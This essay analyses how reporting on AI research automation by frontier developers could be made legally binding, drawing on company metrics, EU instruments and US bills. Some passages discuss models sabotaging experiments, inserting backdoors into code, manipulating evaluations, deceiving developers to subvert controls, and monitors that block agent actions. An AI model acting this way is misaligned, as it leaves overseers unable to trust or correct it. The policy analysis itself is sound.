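# How reporting on the automation of AI research could be made legally binding

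## What is automated in AI research, and what makes a report binding

AI research automation, which many sources call AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. The companies that train the most capable general models, which statutes call frontier developers, now use their current models to do much of the work on the next ones. Governments and the public learn how far this has gone mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Whether the law could compel companies to report it depends partly on what there is to report and partly on what makes a report mandatory rather than voluntary.

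### The work that models now do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results. Each stage can be automated to any degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out all four stages.

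*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws the boundary differently. It includes chip design but counts only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, whereas Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security. The difference would matter in a statute, because a developer that had to report only on capabilities work could leave out a model that helps to build the safeguards for its own successor.

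*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives concrete examples, including one about training code. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the program. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so the task is about as favourable to a model as any could be.

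Running experiments is messier. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days, but this is a single episode that the company selected.

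Choosing the next experiment is the hardest of these tasks to automate and the hardest to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. Because the sample includes only moments when the human chose poorly, and the judge is also a Claude model, the figure is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

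OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points to the same unevenness. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that output grew in all six between January and August 2026. But high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities.

### Why outsiders cannot see it

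Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases that model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats "internal use" and "internal deployment" as synonyms, but authors disagree about the scope. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) confines the term to systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that limit, because a model sold to the public may also write training data or maintain the training pipeline inside the company. The wider definition seems clearly better for a reporting duty, because under the narrow one developers could stop reporting a model once they released it, even though it was still doing the same work internally.

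Companies generally use a new model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that the interval has probably shortened since then, but is still usually weeks or months. The internal versions may also lack the safety filters that the public versions have.

Companies may never release some models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought a company would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its output. In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 30 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that authorities risk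 learning of real capabilities only after a considerable delay, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia.

Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens when a model is used only internally. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because a regulator needs information to know where to look, but could compel that information only if it were already looking.

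### Why governments want to know

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities, sets out three worries. First, progress could outrun the institutions and defences meant to cope with it. For instance, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Second, as people lose their part in the research, they could also lose oversight of it and the expertise to notice when a model introduces an error into its successor. Third, a company or state with a large private lead could escape the checks that work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others.

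The size of these effects is disputed. Much of the disagreement about pace concerns a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each improvement in AI adds to the automated workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. Chan, Winter and their co-authors cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are highly uncertain, apply only after full automation, and assume that no shortage of computing power or data slows progress.

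Present evidence is mixed too. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, note that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a faster trend since its Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Automation could even make oversight easier, because models leave logs of their work that are easier to audit than anything a human researcher leaves behind.

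Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the size of Anthropic's claimed gain and treats it as a question that measurement could resolve, leading people on both sides to change their forecasts. Toner and colleagues are less hopeful that better data would settle the matter. They found that workshop participants who expected fast progress could explain away contrary evidence as a passing bottleneck, while those who expected a plateau could explain it away as a run of unusually easy tasks. They still favoured collecting the evidence, and this seems right. A better estimate of *r*, for example, requires knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and only the companies have those accounts.

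Support for mandatory reporting also comes from within the industry. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

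### The five elements of a binding report

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient by a deadline, with a sanction for failure.

1. Who must report. A law needs a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, revenue or capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues would direct the strictest duties at companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass some meaningful level of it. A threshold that depends on public release would miss a company that keeps its best model at home.
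2. What they must report. This can be a number, a document or an answer to a set question. The more the wording leaves to the company, the less one report can be compared with another, or with the same company's last one.
3. To whom. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, ask four things of a government recipient: it should be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it, and do so independently. These are not formalities. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the United States centre that tests AI models had $10 million a year, no permanent leader and an informal instruction to report to a White House office.
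4. When. Product laws usually attach duties to a launch, but a model in internal use can change from week to week without one. The alternatives are a fixed calendar, a trigger such as a major new internal version, or both. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.
5. With what sanction. A penalty for lateness alone does little. It has to reach false and incomplete answers as well, and somebody must have the means to detect them.

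A duty with all five might require every developer above a set capability to send the regulator, within two weeks of the end of each quarter, the share of its research tasks that models completed with only high-level supervision, with a fine if the answer is late, missing or false. If the duty instead required "a summary of internal AI use", the developer could write that its models assist its researchers under human supervision. That would be true, and the developer would face no fine as long as it sent the summary to the regulator on time. It could submit the same sentence in spring and autumn even if the models' share of the research had risen from a hundredth to a quarter.

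Charnock and colleagues observe that California's statute and the EU's code of practice both touch on developers' internal use of AI, but neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary publication is not legally binding. OpenAI says it plans to keep publishing about its research automation even without a requirement, but it could drop that plan without breaking any law.

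A published policy can be somewhat more binding. Consumer protection law in the United States and many other countries forbids companies from deceiving the public, so an authority may be able to act against a developer that announces a practice and does not follow it. But the developer can usually rewrite the policy, and the authority has to show that the statement was misleading in a way that mattered.

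A customer, an investor or a government buyer can negotiate a contract that requires regular reports, and can go to court to enforce it. However, normally only the parties to the contract have this right, and they may agree to keep the reports secret or to waive them.

An agency order is a demand from a public authority to a named company. It can specify the questions and the deadline, and a company that ignores it risks court proceedings and penalties. The agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and a company has to answer a one-time order only once.

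A statute binds every company that meets its definition, including companies founded after it passed, and it lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Its weakness is that legislators must choose the wording before they know what they will need to ask companies.

A licence condition is a requirement attached to a permission, and a company that breaches it can lose the right to carry on the activity. For most businesses, that would be far worse than a fine. American nuclear plants operate under licences, and Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator's inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data. A licence condition requires a statute that forbids the activity without a licence.

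This ranking reflects how hard it is for a company to get out of reporting, not how informative its reports are. A detailed voluntary account can contain more information than a vague statutory summary.

### The four EU instruments

The AI Act is a European Union (EU) regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it and left some of the detail to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

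The Commission can use a delegated act to supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, for instance by adding an item to a list in an annex, but only where the law empowers it to. Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within a set period, and either can revoke the power.

An implementing act sets uniform conditions, such as a common form or procedure, for carrying out duties already in the law. A committee of member state representatives normally votes on the draft. Delegated and implementing acts are both binding law once in force.

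Guidelines are the Commission's published interpretation of the law. They create no duties, and the Court of Justice can reject that interpretation. But companies have good reason to follow them where the Commission also enforces the law.

A code of practice is voluntary. Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign the EU's 2025 code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do not sign must still comply and show it in some other way.

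Suppose the Commission wanted every provider to state what share of its research its models carry out. It could add that figure to a list of required information through a delegated act, if the law gave it the power to amend the list. If the law already required the figure, the Commission could prescribe how providers submit it through an implementing act. It could also issue guidelines explaining that, in its view, a broader item already on the list includes the figure. A code of practice could contain a commitment to supply the figure, but the commitment would apply only to providers that signed the code.

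## What a report would contain, and what companies publish now

A law requiring a company to report what share of its research its models carry out would have to specify how to calculate that share, and there is no agreed method yet. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics because any single one can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A mandatory report could plausibly include six of them, which concern how a company runs its research rather than how its models score on tests.

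### Six candidate metrics

AI use in high-stakes decisions is the metric that most directly shows who is in charge. Chan and colleagues would have a company list its most consequential choices, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model, and survey the researchers involved. The researchers would report whether a model generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also report how crucial the model was and what oversight people exercised. A company could add these questions to the sign-off it already requires for a training run. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down how much they had relied on a model.

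Researcher time allocation is the percentage of working time that researchers spend on each activity, measured with tracking software. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to prompting models and reviewing their output is strong evidence of automation. The metric also indicates how much researchers check that output. But the software captures only what happens on a screen, and staff may object to the surveillance.

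AI subversion incidents are attempts by a model, successful or not, to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor into production code or manipulating an evaluation. For each one, the company would record the model and the task, how it detected the attempt, how severe the damage was or could have been, and whether the behaviour looked goal-directed or more like a misread instruction. A low count is hard to interpret, because a company with poor monitoring will find few incidents. For the same reason, a law that penalised companies for high counts would reward poor monitoring.

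Researcher headcount covers the number and seniority of AI researchers in each team and how much their performance varies, for which salaries or computing budgets can serve as a proxy. It excludes people who build products on top of existing models. A falling headcount could suggest automation, but a company might well hire more researchers as its models improve, because human work becomes more valuable as long as some step still depends on it.

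The distribution of computing power is how much a company uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, experiments, running models internally and serving customers. The most useful comparison is between the last two. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal use of models grows much faster than customer use, models are probably doing more of the research.

The capital share of research spending has a simple formula:

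capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Total spending includes labour, computing and everything else. It is probably the easiest of the six to report, since companies already keep the accounts and tax law defines R&D. But it is among the hardest to interpret, because a larger training run or more expensive chips would raise it even if people did as much of the research as before.

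Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for four of these: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. They recommend that companies track time allocation and headcount themselves, though outsiders can partly estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn. The reasons for confidentiality are mostly commercial. For example, figures on computing power would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them.

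They also suggest that the reports could be industry-wide aggregates. This would protect the companies, but it would hide much of what a government needs to know. Suppose models lead 1% of the research at each of five equally large developers, and then one developer reaches 26%. The industry average would rise to only 6%, and the government could not tell whether the share had risen sharply at one company or slightly at all five.

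### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI does most of the work, and a person sets the task in broad terms and supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above in August, and none at AL5.

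Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and according to its post on the index, its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged two weaknesses: the field has no standard methodology, and having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The same post contained figures on monitoring and safety. About 30,000 agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August and found that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, which implies more than 21,000 blocked actions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.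 These figures are useful, but they don't count subversion incidents, because a blocked action could be attempted sabotage or just a clumsy command.

An older figure, Anthropic's best known, comes from *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. According to a footnote, the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. The Decoder's headline about the document used the figure of over 90%, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) used the lower one.

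Neither figure translates directly into faster research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research has published a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

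OpenAI instead measures how much its research organisation uses AI. In *Research acceleration*, it reported that by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile user was using more than $7,000.

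An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. Agents therefore account for about 76% of the combined hours. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full workday to OpenAI's figure, so comparing the 76% with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show that OpenAI has automated three times as much of its research.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic's raters might class such a task as led by AI or as a collaboration, depending on how much weight they gave the intervention.

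Other answers contain no numbers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published company answers about internal AI use in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote two of them. OpenAI said that AI assistance is "used in practically all parts of the company". Google said it used AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Both answers may well be accurate, but neither gives a figure that could be compared with next year's.

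None of these figures has been independently checked. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics. The closest to an independent check so far is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February. METR cited its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. But METR was reviewing an argument about earlier models, months before the index came out.

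### One laboratory, six percentages

The following numbers are invented. They describe one laboratory in one quarter, with two defensible definitions for each measure.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | AI-written lines among those merged into production | 800,000 of 1,000,000 | 80% |
| Code share | The same, plus scripts and experimental code | 2,250,000 of 2,500,000 | 90% |
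| AI-led share | Tasks, each counted once | 260 of 1,000 | 26% |
| AI-led share | Tasks, weighted by the hours a skilled person would need | 1,300 of 13,000 | 10% |
| Capital share | All computing for R&D | $600m of $1,000m | 60% |
| Capital share | The same, without the final training run of a commercial model | $200m of $600m | 33% |

The code share rises under the wider definition because models write nearly all of the laboratory's throwaway scripts. The AI-led share falls when it is measured in hours, because the tasks models lead are mostly short. The capital share depends on whether accountants treat a $400 million training run as research or as the cost of making a product.

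The measures also respond differently to change. Suppose that six months earlier the laboratory's models led only 1% of tasks, and running them internally cost $10 million a quarter instead of $50 million. If all other spending was the same, the capital share under the wider definition was 58%. Over the six months, it rose by less than two percentage points, while the AI-led share, counted by task, rose by 25. A government that received only the capital share would probably not have noticed the increase in AI-led work.

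A laboratory that could change its definition each quarter could hide the rise in automation without lying. For example, it could count tasks in spring, weight them by hours in autumn, and report an increase from 1% to 10%.

### What a rule has to fix

A reporting rule should first specify the unit of measurement, because the unit determines which work counts for most. High-level planning made up so little of OpenAI's agent output partly because the company measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Writing the code for an experiment can take many thousands of tokens, while a recommendation to cancel the experiment might take 20. If a government wants to know how far models influence decisions, the rule should require companies to count decisions.

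The denominator needs as much care. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its usage figures cover most but not all of its agents' work. The choice of cases can matter just as much. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, its best model scored 64%. When Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

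A report that covers only one model can mislead too. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of evidence about its hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A report on Astra alone would have suggested a sharp slowdown, although the total hardly changed.

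Anthropic measured the share of its research computing that went to safety during a single week in July. The share was about 6%, or 12% for research that AI was driving. A company free to choose its week could choose a flattering one, so a rule should require figures for the whole quarter. The rule should also fix the starting point, because press accounts date the rise in Anthropic's index from February, while Chan, Winter and colleagues date it from March.

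The method has to specify who or what does the rating. If Anthropic replaced the model that rates its research with a newer one, the index could change even if the research had not. A rule could require the developer to rate one quarter's research with both the old and new models, and to keep the underlying records for an auditor. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol, which would also make companies easier to compare.

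A rule should also require companies to report their measurements as well as the conclusions they draw from them. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of researchers' work would be enough. A regulator that received only Anthropic's conclusion could not judge between the two estimates.

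Finally, a named executive would have to sign the report, certifying that its figures were complete and accurate. This would give the regulator someone to question, and give the executive a personal reason to find out how staff had produced the figures. OpenAI published its September account under the company's name rather than a named author's (Fortune, 2026), as is normal for a blog post.

### Whether the law should require these figures

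Chan, Winter and colleagues urge policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports on key indicators to governments and outside auditors. Companies could otherwise automate much of their research before anybody outside noticed. If progress accelerated sharply, legislators would not have time to design a reporting system from scratch. Some companies already track indicators voluntarily, but their reports are incomplete and uneven.

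Under the proposal, companies would report the degree of automation and supply evidence on how far computing power, data and slow experiments hold back progress, how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they decide to expand a research model's internal use, and what incidents their internal models have been involved in.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want companies to publish much of the same information. Their list includes the scale and sophistication of the tasks companies delegate to AI, how often people review the work or intervene, and the gap in ability between internal and public models. But they recommend against a legal mandate for these metrics. They would instead rely on employees to press their leaders for openness, and on industry bodies to restore it as a norm.

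They want Congress to mandate other measures: disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and publication of the documents that describe the values and principles a company trains its models to follow. They think bills already before Congress would achieve most of this.

Their reasons come mainly from their criteria for any near-term policy on automated research. Such a policy should target activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Incident reports and risk management easily meet these criteria. The share of research that AI leads meets them less clearly, because a high share is not in itself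 a harm.

They object to a mandate mainly for reasons other than secrecy. They consider the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable, except for some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, and they describe the public interest in company-level figures as extraordinary, so their opposition is somewhat puzzling. They also point out that American companies used to publish far more about their methods. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described the architecture, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. But voluntary norms can easily lapse. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main stage of training.

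Chan and colleagues list limitations of their own metrics that are stronger arguments against a mandate. Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened. A single task that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress even when models do nearly everything else. Automating that last task could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and a mandate could easily strengthen that motive.

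These are good reasons not to write one percentage into a statute or let it trigger restrictions automatically, but they are weaker reasons for a government to go without the figures. An agency could collect several metrics, revise the definitions as measurement improved, and compare the results with the company's accounts. The case for mandatory confidential reports seems stronger than the case against. Fist and colleagues' criteria weigh mostly against elaborate regulation, and a quarterly report of figures that companies largely keep already would be simple. Their alternative, a duty to report incidents, produces no information until something goes wrong.

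### The test case

The test case is a developer whose models go from leading about 1% of its AI research to leading 26% in about six months. The developer uses the models only internally, and no incident occurs. As in Anthropic's index, a model "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

The test case applies Anthropic's percentages to a hypothetical developer. Anthropic sells its models, has reported security incidents and chose to publish its figures. The hypothetical developer has not released the models that do the research, has found nothing that a statute would class as an incident, and has published nothing about the rise in the percentage. It is large enough to meet each law's threshold. It tracks the percentage internally, so it could report the figure if required. It has not concluded that the models pose a catastrophic risk,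 the statutory category of severe harm that triggers many duties on frontier developers.

The question for each law is whether this developer would have to report the rise itself, and if so, to whom and how soon. A duty to disclose that the models exist, or to describe in general terms how the company manages internal use, is only a partial answer because the developer could comply without revealing the rise. If reports are annual, the whole increase could take place between one report and the next.

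## Federal reporting in the United States: the 2024 survey and the 2026 bills

The United States government has only once compelled AI companies to report on models still in development, through a mandatory survey in January 2024. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the survey into quarterly reports but never finalised it. Three bills introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026 would create new federal reporting requirements. The test-case developer could probably comply with all three without reporting the rise from 1% to 26%.

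### The 2024 survey

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to provide information regularly. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order also covered anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster.

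An executive order directs government officials and can impose duties on private companies only if a statute authorises it. This one relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security exercises it. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

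On 26 January 2024, the bureau sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reports regular, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

The statute the bureau was using required it to justify its questions on defence grounds. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already relied on AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. A question about the automation of AI research could plausibly be justified the same way, because a military that buys AI from a few companies has good reason to know how fast they can produce the next model and how much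 of that work their staff still do.

### What the proposed rule required

A company would have had to notify the bureau if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetical steps). The same applied if it acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines. A cluster at that limit would need at least about 12 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

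Neither threshold depended on releasing a model, so a company that kept its best model for internal use would still have had to report.

Notifications were due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to fill gaps in its answers and seven to clarify anything unclear. After reporting a training run or cluster, a company with nothing new to report had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters in a row.

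The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, and the security measures around them;
- who holds the model's weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them;
- other information on safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

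The bureau wanted test results on biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-replication. It did not mention automated research, but these four topics were a minimum, and self-replication is broad enough to include it.

The bureau's usual surveys of other industries suit the subject even better because they routinely cover employment, financial performance, investment and R&D. These topics are close to researcher headcount and the capital share, two of the six metrics in the previous section.

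Suppose the share of research that models lead at the test-case developer starts rising in February and reaches 26% in August. The developer is planning a large training run, so it notifies the bureau by 15 July. If the bureau sends its questions on 1 August and asks about this share, the developer has to answer by the end of the month, and the government would learn of the rise almost as soon as it happened. But if the bureau doesn't ask about it, the developer could answer every question fully and never mention the figure. A developer with no large training run or new cluster to report would only have to confirm this by email, even if its existing models were taking over more of the research.

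### What remains of the survey power

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. In mid-November AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal. President Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The simplest explanation for the rule's failure is that the bureau ran out of time. It had about three months to consider the comments and issue a final version, and the new administration did not want to complete the rule.

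The revocation removed Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, along with the definitions and topics that the proposed rule had taken from the order. It did not change the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can amend. A president could therefore order a new survey that included research automation without new legislation, as long as section 705 was in force.

Section 705 may no longer be in force as of December 2026. Like some other parts of the Act, it expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025. A survey sent now would bind companies only if Congress has extended the section past that date.

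Even if the power is available, a new president can end any reporting system that depends on it, as happened here. To see a trend over several years, the government would need a reporting duty that survives a change of administration, which in practice means a statute.

### The three House bills

All three bills would send information to the Commerce Department, but they differ in who must report and why.

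| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9925 | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 10180 |
| Introduced in 2026 | 23 July | 25 June | August |
| Who reports | Developers above thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Developers that agree to government testing |
| Main content | Catastrophic risk from internal use; safety incidents | Incidents and dangerous capabilities | AI's part in developing the tested model |
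| Deadline | Every three months; 72 hours for incidents | Seven days | On request |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day | None |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It turns one part of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, into a separate bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates disagreed on whether it was good enough.

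The duty to report on internal use applies to "large" frontier developers. These have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years, they have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer must meet both financial thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would be exempt. This is odd for a rule about internal use, since a company that only uses its models internally may well have little revenue.

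A large developer would have to assess the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models and send Commerce a confidential summary at least every three months, unless Commerce agreed to a different schedule that the developer proposed.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated research is not on this list. A developer might discuss it because it makes a loss of control more likely, but the bill leaves that judgement to the developer.

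The test-case developer would send two summaries while the share of its research led by AI was rising. It could write in both that it had assessed its internal models and found no catastrophic risk. Commerce would learn that the developer used the models internally, but not that they now led a quarter of its research.

Commerce might be able to fix this by regulation. The bill lets it prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, so a standard form could include a line for the share of research that models lead. A developer could argue that power over formats does not let Commerce demand new content. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would support that argument because it describes the bill's rulemaking authority as narrow.

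The 72-hour duty would not help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. These are theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Even a steep rise in automation is not an incident. A model that sabotaged a few experiments might not meet the test for deception either, although Chan and colleagues' metric of subversion incidents would count every attempt.

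The bill's audits are more promising. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. It would assess the developer's safeguards, including those for internal use, and report to Commerce at least every six months. If new capabilities made the safeguards inadequate, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

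A competent verifier would probably find the 26% figure, since the test-case developer tracks it. The verifier might well report the figure, because safeguards that were adequate when models led 1% of the research may be too weak at 26%. But the bill requires an opinion on the safeguards, so the verifier could approve them without mentioning the figure. Commerce could still ask for the supporting material and find the figure there, if it knew what to look for.

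### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the only one of the three bills that makes automated research itself a reason to report. The Commerce Department would first designate the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report any of several listed activities, including evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. Developers would have to report such evidence only if they know or reasonably believe that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

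The word "unprompted" could defeat the purpose of the clause. Models that do research normally work from instructions, and even the tasks that a model "leads" in Anthropic's index begin with a person's prompt. On a literal reading, every task in the test case is therefore prompted, and the developer could automate 26% of its research, or 90%, without having to report under this clause.

Moran seems to have meant something wider. His press release, which Capitol Releases reposted, describes evidence that a model can "autonomously" accelerate AI development. A model that receives a one-line goal and spends two days designing, running and analysing experiments is autonomous in the ordinary sense, even though a person prompted it. Commerce could adopt this reading in its guidelines, or use its power under the bill to add other reportable capabilities by regulation. It would be safer for Congress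 to replace "when unprompted" with a phrase such as "with only high-level human direction".

Another difficulty is that the clause covers what a model can do, while the test case concerns how much it does. The developer's models were already leading 1% of the research at the start. If that showed the necessary ability, the developer would report then, before most of the rise. The bill requires supplemental reports when "additional material information" becomes available, and a jump to 26% seems material. But the bill doesn't require a percentage, so a developer could report only that its models were now "more widely used in research".

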